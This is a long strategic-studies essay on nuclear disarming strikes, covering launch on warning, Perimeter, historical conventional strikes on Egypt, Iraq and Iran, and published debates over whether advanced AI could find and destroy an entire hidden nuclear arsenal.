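A state that can't hide its missiles may still be able to fire them before they are destroyed. Under a policy called launch on warning, it fires as soon as sensors report an attack. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach its target, which may be enough time for the victim to detect it, decide and fire, so the attack destroys only empty silos. Both superpowers acquired this ability in the 1970s and 1980s, and Blair and Chen write that it became the preferred option in their war plans. Neither had much confidence that its forces, and especially its command system, could absorb a full attack and still respond.

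The attacker's estimate of its prospects depends on how likely it thinks the victim is to fire in time. A strike with a 90% chance of destroying every weapon on the ground has only a 45% chance of preventing retaliation if there is a 50% chance that the victim launches before it arrives. Blair and Chen believed that accurate submarine missiles, which could arrive sooner, had given the United States a slight lead in this race since the 1990s. But they put the lead at seconds or a few minutes at most, and thought no careful planner could rely on it.

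Launch on warning protects the arsenal but makes the decision worse, because leaders have only minutes to judge whether the warning is real and choose a response. In practice they would be following a checklist. A false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983 could start the war that the policy is meant to deter. Even if the yearly chance of such a mistake were only 1%, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40%. A state that rides out the attack avoids this risk, but it needs weapons and a command system that will survive.

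The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with the shared failure of command. A reader commenting on Podvig's essay summarises the account of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on such systems. In a crisis, the leadership could give preliminary permission to a crew in a heavily protected command centre. The crew would order the missile forces to fire only if they had that permission, had lost all contact with the leadership, and had received sensor signals of nuclear explosions. They would send the order by launching rockets that broadcast it in flight.

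Western writers often call the system the "Dead Hand", as though it were fully automatic. Another commenter in the same discussion describes it as essentially a communication system and believes that a truly automatic version was under development but never deployed. A passage quoted there from Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces describes one automatic mode that the designers considered, in which, after a warning, the rockets would have launched at the end of a countdown unless someone sent a message to stop them. The Soviet Union rejected this mode for fear that the message might not get through.

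In the earlier example, an attack had a 30% chance of cutting off every surviving weapon. A backup that worked nine times in ten would reduce this to 3%, and the overall chance of no retaliation from about 30% to less than 4%. Perimeter could also make launch on warning less tempting, since leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether an alarm was real. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it did less to deter an attack than it might have.

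### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called the same problem between states the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

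A state that fears attack may do better to strike first, even if both it and its enemy would much rather have peace. Suppose two states lose nothing if neither attacks. A state loses 20 if it strikes first and 100 if its enemy does, and if both decide to strike, each is equally likely to be first. Let p be the probability that the enemy has decided to strike. A state that waits loses 100p on average, while one that strikes loses 20(1 − p) + 60p, or 20 + 40p. Striking is therefore better when p is above 1/3.

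If both states have secure second strikes, going first helps much less. Suppose the first striker now loses 90 instead of 20. A state then does better to strike only if it is about 95% sure that the enemy will. Each state can therefore be more suspicious of the other without having reason to strike, even though neither has become more peaceful or trusting. Wohlstetter's shelters and the submarines' hiding places are useful for the same reason. In this respect, a state may be safer when its enemy's weapons are secure as well as its own.

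Two vulnerable states can each come to have a reason to attack just by thinking about what the other is thinking, even if nothing else has happened. A government that puts the chance of an enemy attack at one in four would still wait. But if the enemy overestimates that government's fear, the enemy may put its own chance of being attacked at two in five and decide to strike. Once the first government realises this, it has good reason to strike too.

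A stronger side that prepares a disarming strike therefore changes its opponent's behaviour before destroying anything. Unlike Conway's angel, a nuclear state that sees its options disappearing can use them before they are gone. It may fire on a doubtful warning, or give more officers the power to launch. It can also send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles into the countryside, so that the stronger side has to search for them again.

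Lieber and Press treat such steps in a crisis as dangerous. Blair and Chen agree that the transition is dangerous but object that dispersal could leave both sides safer once it is complete, because the stronger side could no longer disarm the weaker. The danger is greatest while dispersal is under way. In Powell's model of preventive war, a declining state might have years to decide whether to fight. A government that sees its opponent's launchers starting to leave their garrisons may have only hours before it loses the chance to disarm that opponent, and it can't be sure whether the launchers are leaving to hide or to fire.

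## Disarming strikes with conventional weapons: Egypt, Iraq and Iran

No government has carried out a disarming strike on a nuclear power. The closest evidence comes from attacks with conventional weapons on air forces, reactors and missile launchers. Those attackers had an easier task, because a surviving missile with an ordinary warhead can't destroy a city. Israel hit almost everything it aimed at in Egypt in 1967 and in Iraq in 1981, but both countries later found other ways to threaten it. The United States and its allies did worse against Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since June 2025, Israel and the United States have tried to remove several of Iran's options at once, and as of early December 2026 the conflict was unresolved.

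### The Egyptian air force, 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel decided to attack, and wanted first to remove Egypt's ability to bomb Israeli cities and troops. On the morning of 5 June it sent all but about a dozen of its 200 or so combat jets against Egypt's airfields. In roughly three hours they destroyed close to 300 of about 420 Egyptian combat aircraft, nearly all of them on the ground. Israel lost 19 aircraft that day, including losses in its afternoon attacks on Egypt's allies.

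Surprise worked partly because Egypt was predictable. Its fighters patrolled at dawn, when it expected an attack. The Israeli jets arrived at 8:45 Cairo time, after the patrols had landed and while many senior officers were still on their way to work. They had flown low over the Mediterranean, below the radar, without using their radios. They first bombed the runways so that the Egyptian aircraft could not take off, then attacked the aircraft, which stood in the open. Ground crews refuelled and rearmed the returning jets in about ten minutes, and the attacks were so frequent that Egyptian leaders claimed American and British aircraft had joined in.

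Israel was also lucky. A Jordanian radar station saw the jets and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had just changed their codes and could not read it. Egyptian anti-aircraft crews had orders to hold their fire because the commander of the armed forces was in the air that morning. The plan could have gone badly wrong, since it left only a dozen jets to defend Israel.

With almost no Egyptian aircraft overhead, the Israeli army took Sinai within days. But Egypt had lost far fewer pilots than aircraft in the strike, and the Soviet Union replaced most of the aircraft within a year. Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft. In March 1969 it began the War of Attrition, a long artillery campaign across the Suez Canal. When Israel answered with air raids deep inside Egypt, the Soviet Union sent thousands of soldiers to operate anti-aircraft missiles. After the ceasefire of August 1970, Egypt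 moved missile batteries up to the canal.

These missiles gave Egypt an option it had not had in 1967. On 6 October 1973 its army crossed the canal under their protection, without first defeating the Israeli air force. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the war, most of them to ground-based missiles and guns. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it could strike Israeli airfields. Israel's success in 1967 may have encouraged this mistake by suggesting that any serious war would begin with a similar air strike.

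### The Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. A reactor is a large, fixed building that takes years to replace, which made it an even easier target than parked aircraft. But the raid left Iraq with its scientists, a smaller reactor at the same site and the highly enriched uranium that France had supplied as reactor fuel, which can also be used to make a bomb.

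Many people regard the raid as a model of successful prevention because Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States ten years later. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the raid and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 delayed both countries' programmes for much longer than technical problems might have. It also warns that Israel's enemies have learned from the two raids and made later targets harder to attack.

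The historical evidence from Iraq is less favourable. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiency, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb a decade later. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, adds that the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium.

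The disagreement is mainly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Those who defend the raid assume that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, would have used the reactor to build a bomb sooner or later. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that he had no weapons programme in 1981, the raid removed an option he had not yet decided to use and gave him a reason to want another. Her claim about 1981 is open to some doubt, because Iraqi scientists may have had their own motives for describing their early work as peaceful. Her account of the years after the raid is easier to check, because United Nations inspectors found the programme after 1991.

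The raid also made the next attack harder. After 1981 Iraq worked on enriching uranium in secret, at many sites. When the American air campaign began in January 1991, planners had two nuclear targets on their list. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites. The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure: Opening Pandora's Box?* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Iraq's programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

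### The search for Scuds, 1991

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it into the war and split the American-led coalition, which included Arab states. The coalition wanted to take this option away. It had found 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, and its aircraft destroyed or disabled them in the first days. Iraq never tried to use these positions and instead fired from about 36 trucks, which crews hid by day in buildings or covered trenches and drove out mainly at night.

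The *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume V* (1993), part of an official American study, counts 88 Scud launches and concludes that the coalition never fully suppressed the launchers. According to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a summary of the survey's findings by the pseudonymous writer secretaryrofdefenserock, pilots and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq is thought to have had. A later intelligence assessment cited in the survey could not confirm that American aircraft had destroyed even one. Almost all of the reported launchers seem to have been decoys, fuel trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on a heat sensor.

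The search for launchers failed despite a large effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, or about 70 for each launcher, though many hit fixed sites or went on to attack something else. The basic problem was delay, since a launcher could drive five miles in the ten minutes after it fired, leaving an aircraft with 78 square miles to search, according to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Pilots saw 42 launches but managed to attack the site in only eight cases. The Iraqis also often waited for low cloud, which made the search harder.

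American officers had reason to expect this. In a test before the war, the aircraft that later hunted the Scuds found a launcher less than half the time, even when their crews knew its exact coordinates. Their commanders thought the missiles militarily unimportant and made no plan to search for them.

Iraq fired less often as the war went on. GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's archive on the war, gives an average of five missiles a day for the first ten days and one a day for the remaining 33, and attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt. The air power survey agrees that the hunt had an effect, but says it worked by disrupting roads and endangering launch crews, since there is little sign that Iraq was running out of launchers. The coalition made firing a Scud harder and more dangerous without removing the option. Launches increased again in the last two weeks, and on 25 February a Scud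 hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

The campaign still achieved its main political purpose, which was to keep Israel out of the war. The visible American search for the launchers probably helped, as did the Patriot anti-missile batteries the United States sent to Israel. An attacker may therefore get what it wants even if its search finds nothing, but only if the surviving weapons do limited damage.

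### Iran's uranium

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. They mainly wanted to remove Iran's option of making highly enriched uranium for a bomb, although Iran has always denied wanting one. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant but one. Iran had declared that plant, at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any nuclear material.

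The uranium is a harder target than the plants. On the day the war began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reported in January 2026 that this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. An attacker who destroyed nine tenths of the stockpile would leave enough for about one bomb.

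The published statements about the uranium have become less certain over time:

- In February 2026, Iran maintained that the uranium lay under the rubble of the bombed sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was confident that it had survived and that Iran could use it, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran capable of producing several nuclear bombs*.
- In April, Grossi thought that most of it was probably still at Isfahan, which the bombing had damaged less than other sites (Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026) carried his remarks).
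- In June, the IAEA told member states that it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* quotes the document.
- In September, Grossi told the agency's board that it had been unable to verify the programme for over a year, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported.

Before the attack, inspectors were supposed to check the stockpile every month. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation and barred them from the bombed sites, though by January 2026 they had visited all 13 declared sites that the attackers had not bombed. The attack therefore destroyed most of Iran's known means of enriching uranium, and also most of the outside world's knowledge of what was left. In the game with the hidden rock, this is equivalent to destroying several open boxes and having the opponent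 close the others.

None of this shows that Iran is close to a bomb. It may have lost the equipment and people to finish one, and nobody has published evidence that it is building one. But the remaining uncertainty has proved hard to remove by bombing. The United States and Israel attacked Natanz again on 21 March 2026, and at the end of October Trump was still naming a suspected nuclear complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a target to "take care of", according to CBS News' *Live Updates* of 2 November. Trump has also demanded that Iran hand over the uranium. This is coercion in Schelling's sense, because Iranians would have to dig up the material and deliver it.

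### Iran's leaders and missiles

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Their first attack, of nearly 900 airstrikes, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of officials. Trump's stated aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, eliminate its navy and prevent it from getting nuclear weapons (Goel, 2026, *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*).

In theory, killing the people who give the orders can disable a whole arsenal at once, but it didn't in Iran. The Revolutionary Guards, who control most of Iran's missiles, fired at Israel and at American bases the day Khamenei was killed. Iran's armed forces had planned to decentralise if they lost contact with their commanders. Eight days later, a clerical assembly named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Israeli strikes in March also killed Ali Larijani,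 the head of the national security council, and by November someone else held his post. Iranian forces fired at an American aircraft a week before Trump declared on 9 November that the United States had "decapitated" Iran.

The size of Iran's remaining missile arsenal is disputed. In April 2026 the White House claimed to have "razed" the arsenal and Iran's capacity to build more missiles, but American intelligence agencies disagreed. The table gives the main published estimates. Those for 2025 come from Fox News' *Iran says it can strike the US and Israel for two years*, and those for February and April 2026 from Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes*. The May figures are from a CIA assessment that the Washington Post obtained and secretaryrofdefenserock discusses. Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* relays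 The Wall Street Journal's November estimate.

| Date | Ballistic missiles | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war of June 2025 | about 3,000 | 500 to 600 |
| After the war of June 2025 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 150 to 200 |
| 28 February 2026 | about 2,900 | about 470 |
| Ceasefire, 8 April 2026 | no figure | about half the pre-war number |
| Later in April 2026 | up to 70% of the pre-war number, once dug out | about 60% |
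| May 2026 | about 70% | about 75% |
| November 2026 | 1,500 to 2,500 | no figure |

Business Standard also reports that Iran had fired 2,108 ballistic missiles by 6 April, which is inconsistent with these numbers. If Iran had started with 2,900, it could not have had 2,000 left later that month, even if the bombing had destroyed none. Either the starting estimate was more than 1,000 too low or the counts cover different kinds of missile. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) notes that the agencies have low confidence in the November figure. The attackers therefore know roughly how many buildings and tunnels they have hit, but not how much of the arsenal they have removed.

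Part of the recovery was possible because the bombing had buried weapons without destroying them. Aircraft collapsed the entrances to underground bases, trapping the launchers inside, and Iran dug out about 100 of them in the days after the ceasefire. American forces had better sensors than in 1991, and War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. But Iran is larger and more mountainous than western Iraq, and its air defences could still threaten the slow drones that watch for launchers. Secretaryrofdefenserock cautions that nobody outside the two governments knows how much effort went into hunting launchers, so the attackers' other priorities, as well as good hiding, may explain why so many survived.

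The bombing weakened Iran but did not leave it unable to respond. By one Western estimate, Iran was making about 50 ballistic missiles a month in November 2026, roughly half its earlier rate. The fighting was also very one-sided. About 1,700 Iranian civilians had reportedly died by 28 July, while CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported 11 American service members killed by enemy fire by the end of October.

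### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran's most effective response was to attack ships with drones and missiles in the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel along its southern coast that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil supply. Traffic fell sharply, and by 3 March 2026 a commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy was claiming full control of the strait. Iran didn't need to win the missile contest to do this, because it can threaten a tanker with only a few weapons that the other side hasn't found, and it can choose the ship and the day.

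The United States soon turned from brute force to coercion. On 21 March Trump threatened to destroy Iran's energy infrastructure unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours, then postponed the attack twice. After peace talks failed in April, the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to reopen the strait and lift the blockade, but it broke down in July after attacks on American ships, and Trump restored the blockade. Each side was using oil exports to put pressure on the other, with Iran holding up other countries' shipments and the United States holding up Iran's.

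The closure also hurt the American government at home. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance acknowledged that the war and its effect on energy prices had contributed to their party's loss of both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Six days later Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over".

The conflict was not over in early December. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports Iranian claims that two more oil tankers struck mines on 29 November. On 1 December Trump said that he no longer needed an agreement and would keep up the blockade for as long as necessary. The same day, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* of 2 December, Iranian officials claimed to have plans to break the blockade, and the speaker of parliament warned that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody would. In an interview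 reported on 30 November by Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026), the head of Iran's security council also threatened new targets, the AI data centres that American companies are developing in the region.

An attacker can list an enemy's missiles and count how many it has destroyed, but it can't anticipate everything the enemy might do instead. American planners had long known that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz. But removing that option by force would probably have meant holding the coast and clearing every mine, boat and hidden launcher within range, a much larger task than the air campaign Trump ordered.

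### Using the time a strike buys

A successful strike limits what the opponent can do for a time. In 1967 Israel needed only a few days, because its army was ready to take Sinai while Egypt had no air cover. Egypt would have new aircraft a year later, but that was too late to affect the campaign. The strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor gave Israel years, but Israel had no way to use them to stop Iraq from restarting its nuclear program.

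Ground troops have often had to finish what aircraft began. In 1943 and 1944, Allied bombers attacked 96 fixed sites that Germany was building to launch flying bombs at Britain, and the Germans used no more than two of them. They switched to small, camouflaged sites and fired an average of about 80 flying bombs a day in the summer of 1944, despite heavy Allied bombing. The launches stopped when Allied armies overran the launch areas.

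Iraq after 1991 is a partial exception, because inspectors handled the disarmament and the coalition did not occupy the country. During the war, commanders claimed to have destroyed 16 mobile Scud launchers from the air. Time reported that UN inspectors later supervised the destruction of some launchers, and that Iraq claimed to have scrapped the rest. But the inspectors needed a defeated government to let them in, and that government had hidden most of its missile-production equipment and documents before the war.

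The attackers have had no troops in Iran and no inspectors at the bombed sites, so they have had to rely on destroying weapons faster than Iran replaces them. At 50 missiles a month, Iran can replace 600 in a year. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, believes Iran fully rebuilt its arsenal in the eight months between the two wars. In November 2026 an Israeli military official said the Iranians were "rebuilding, rearming" for another major round. To keep the arsenal small by bombing alone, Israel and the United States might have to repeat the campaign every year or two, and each time Iran would have studied the previous campaign.

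## Whether AI could find every hidden nuclear weapon

The attackers in Iran lost track of the uranium and many of the launchers, even with some help from AI. Some analysts expect far more capable AI to do something harder, which is to find and destroy a nuclear power's entire arsenal before that country can retaliate. A more intelligent searcher would presumably do better, but it would have to find nearly all the hidden weapons at once, and some of the obstacles have little to do with intelligence.

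### The case that it could

The argument that AI could find every hidden nuclear weapon depends more on cheap engineering than on clever prediction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do: keep the victim from firing on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the obstacle has always been cost, not physics.

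He illustrates this with an interceptor that costs $10 million and stops a missile that costs $1 million. The side with the missiles can always afford to build more. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the side with the interceptors would gain the advantage. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies as evidence that AI could cut prices. Research and administration make up between about half and 70% of their spending, and most of that is desk work, which AI might take over.

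These accounts support a smaller saving than the hundredfold cost reduction that Pimpale's illustration assumes. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing and changed nothing else, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach the tenfold reduction he forecasts, AI would also have to make parts and production much cheaper. He gives some reason to expect this. For example, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But even a tenfold reduction would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile.

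Missile defence matters to the argument because it lets the attacker miss a few weapons. A strike that destroys each of 100 weapons with probability 0.95 almost never destroys them all, but if interceptors stop each surviving weapon 98% of the time, the chance that none gets through is 90%. Existing defences fall far short of this. In an earlier, longer blog post, pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired six at every incoming missile, it would stop each one about 99% of the time, but it would run out after seven missiles. He thinks AI could make a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable.

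The post's scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038. Pimpale assumes that by then AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work, though it need not be superintelligent, and that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. Like Lieber and Press, he thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would have the best chance, because only a handful of submarines would be hidden. The attacker would look for these with large numbers of satellites and underwater drones, and use fast, accurate weapons to destroy everything else before the victim's leaders could respond. Greater accuracy would also allow smaller warheads, which he estimates could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

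Pimpale estimates that a state could reach this position two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The victim could use that time to build more weapons and hide them better. But he expects the side with better AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the other side can come up with new ones. He acknowledges that his analysis is qualitative, since much of the relevant information is secret, and that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments.

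The current American lead over China, which Pimpale puts at about seven months, would not be enough. If it stayed that size, China would have equally good AI 17 to 53 months before the American build-up was complete. He expects the lead to grow, because governments will guard their secrets more closely and better AI will speed up AI research. This could happen sooner than he assumes. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that leading technologists warned in July that "they could be close to automating AI research."

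### What no intelligence could predict

James Fearon, the political scientist who explained preventive war as a commitment problem, thinks that even superintelligence would probably not make a disarming strike reliable. His argument appears in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in a Perry World House collection. He compares some discussions of advanced AI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If AI can do anything, no policy can protect against it, so he asks what it could not do.

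Fearon's clearest example is a general who chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. An AI could in principle calculate how the coin will land, but it lacks the detailed measurements of the toss that it would need. The earliest it could learn the general's choice is therefore when the order goes out. The same limit applies in matching pennies, and Fearon is right that greater intelligence doesn't remove it.

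He also argues that AI will not be able to predict particular events that arise from complex processes, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year. Too many small, invisible interactions affect the result, as Lorenz found with the weather. This limit seems less relevant to a disarming strike, because the attacker needs to know where the launchers are now, which somebody already knows.

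Fearon raises a more serious problem for the attacker, who would have one chance at a disarming strike and no way to rehearse it at full scale. If the strike depends on 1,000 separate steps and each works 99.99% of the time, the chance that they all work is about 90%. If each works 99.9% of the time, the chance falls to 37%. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a step fails no more than once in 10,000. They can run that many trials on a computer chip, but not on the sinking of a submarine. Backups would make the plan less fragile, and AI might improve the simulations, but Fearon notes that it would be very hard to tell whether the new simulations' forecasts were more accurate or just misleading.

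### When a coin toss gives no protection

Flipping a coin hides the general's choice only until he acts on it. A submarine captain may have chosen a route by rolling dice, but at any moment the submarine is in one place, and a searcher who can see it doesn't have to predict where it is.

Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, and the attacker can hit 100 of them. An attacker who guesses has a 10% chance of destroying the launcher. If the attacker's sensors find the launcher 90% of the time and the attacker guesses the rest of the time, the chance of destroying it rises to 91%. Randomness then protects the launcher only the one time in ten that the sensors miss it. Even that protection helps a larger force, because the attacker has to destroy every launcher.

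A launcher that has been sighted can become unpredictable again by moving. Suppose it reaches a road junction every two minutes and the driver tosses a coin at each one. After two minutes it could be on either of two roads, and after ten minutes on any of 32. An attacker whose weapons take ten minutes to arrive can still be sure of destroying the launcher, whatever the coin tosses, by hitting all 32 roads. Doing this to 100 launchers would take 3,200 warheads. Faster weapons would reduce that number, and cheaper ones would make it easier to afford. Pimpale's argument about costs is therefore a better answer to Fearon than any claim that AI could outguess the driver.

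Fearon also considers an attack on people, in which an AI brainwashes or blackmails those who run a nuclear command system, or even a country's leaders. He says he is "not sure what could be done in that case", though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most serious problems. In a footnote, he considers whether AI could turn generals into enemy agents without their knowledge, but says only that such a power would cause problems far beyond the military. He explicitly excludes effective mind control from his conclusion that a disarming strike is unlikely.

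This exception may be wider than Fearon suggests, because an attacker doesn't need mind control to corrupt an officer. John Walker sold American naval secrets for years for money. An AI that was very good at finding people like him, or at imitating a superior's voice, could do a lot of damage. A government can limit the damage by spreading decisions out. For instance, if each captain chooses a route at sea, nobody on shore can sell it. The attacker would then have to corrupt or disable every captain, and missing one could be as bad as failing to find a submarine.

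### Combining the reports of many sensors

Even if sensors detect every launcher, someone still has to interpret the readings. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data and faster computers can't be relied on to do this. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

The first problem is that the data may be wrong because of faulty instruments, incompetent observers or enemy deception. The searcher therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore. It can't get this theory from the reports themselves, since it doesn't yet know which of them are reliable. It could collect more data to check the theory, but that data might be wrong too. A mistaken theory will make the searcher's conclusions less reliable than having no theory.

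The second reason would apply even if every report were accurate. An article in War on the Rocks describes the task as combining information from multiple sources to estimate the tracks of multiple targets. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, then photographs them again after they have moved. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks across the two pictures, but a standard method finds the best match without trying them all. A third picture raises the number to about 13 trillion, and no known method for three or more pictures always stays fast as the number of trucks grows.

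Each new picture rules out some possibilities, but the searcher also has to reconcile it with all the earlier ones. Geist argues that this work eventually grows faster than anyone can add computing power. A searcher planning a strike has to finish the calculation before the launchers move again, so even an answer that takes a day would come too late.

Lin points out that this argument applies to the worst case, and that real cases may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of points, for example, is also very hard in the worst case, but computers have found the exact answer for more than 80,000 points. Lin adds that a searcher may be able to find a nearly correct answer with far less work.

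Both limits help an attacker less than they would help a delivery company. Nobody arranged those 80,000 points to make the problem hard, but a commander can move launchers in whatever way makes them hardest to follow. A nearly correct answer may also be useless, because an attacker who correctly locates 95 of 100 launchers leaves five that can retaliate. Still, Geist's argument shows only that a searcher can't guarantee success against every possible arrangement. It doesn't show that real commanders could find an arrangement that is hard enough to search, or keep it up for years.

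Geist's argument about deception seems stronger. The hider knows its own launchers and can test disguises against its own version of the enemy's search system, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which disguises it will face. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the hider. Insight Turkey describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI-generated fakes and false radio and radar signals to mislead the searcher or overload it with information.

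Even simple decoys make the problem much harder. Suppose 50 launchers drive around among 450 decoys, and the attacker's AI recognises a real launcher 98% of the time. The AI then has a 64% chance of mistaking at least one real launcher for a decoy. The attacker can avoid this risk by striking all 500 vehicles, but that takes ten times as many warheads. By Pimpale's own reasoning about costs, the hider gains as long as a decoy is cheaper than the warheads needed to destroy it.

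However, the hider's tests are only as reliable as its imitation of the attacker's AI. A state with much weaker AI might approve a disguise that fools its own system but not the attacker's. The Soviet navy made a similar mistake when it sent out submarines for years without realising how easily the Americans could hear them.

### Submarines, launchers and missile defences

The sensors that work best on land can't reach much of the ocean. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping is making the background noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

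AI can pick out a faint signal that people would miss, but it can't recover one that never reached a sensor. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, make the same point about engine noise in churning water. Pimpale's satellites would partly avoid the problem by detecting other traces of a submarine. But he says they would work only in certain conditions and reveal positions only temporarily, so he relies on underwater drones to follow the submarines continuously.

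Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could do this. They have little room for power supplies and can't easily communicate under water. Watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that better AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics. Pimpale might reply that AI will speed up research on batteries too. The two therefore disagree more about how quickly AI could improve the equipment that collects the data than about whether AI could interpret the data.

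Occasional detection may be more dangerous than it sounds, because the attacker can choose which day to strike. The table assumes that the attacker knows how many submarines are at sea, and that its chance of locating each one doesn't depend on whether it locates the others or on the previous day's results.

| Chance of locating each submarine on a given day | Chance of locating both of 2 | Chance of locating all of 10 | Average wait for a day when it locates all 10 |
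|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | about 1,000 days |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | about 9 days |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | less than 2 days |

Blair and Chen thought it absurd to imagine a president waiting for a day when Russia's launchers were all exposed. Their objection is convincing if the wait is 1,000 days, but less so if it is nine. The table also shows why it is risky for a state to keep only one or two submarines at sea. But a storm could hide several submarines at once, and a captain who noticed a drone could try to evade it. The attacker would also have to sink every submarine before any could fire.

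AI is better suited to finding launchers on land. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably already has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an AI. Even if AI can't pinpoint a launcher, it might greatly reduce the area that the attacker has to bombard. But many countermeasures are cheap and simple. Without advanced AI, a state can hang nets over roads, build decoys or make its launchers faster, and in a crisis it could attack the satellites.

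Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite two recent papers on how such contests may develop. In one, Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years. In the other, Thomas MacDonald describes countermeasures that could keep mobile launchers hidden. Both assume the hider has time to respond.

Present missile defences fall even further short of what Pimpale's argument requires. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Pimpale's tenfold saving would reduce this to $350 billion, which the United States could afford, but the system would still be too small to stop a large Russian attack. Fearon adds that a state facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its weapons by other means, such as smuggling them into the attacker's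 country or using underwater vehicles.

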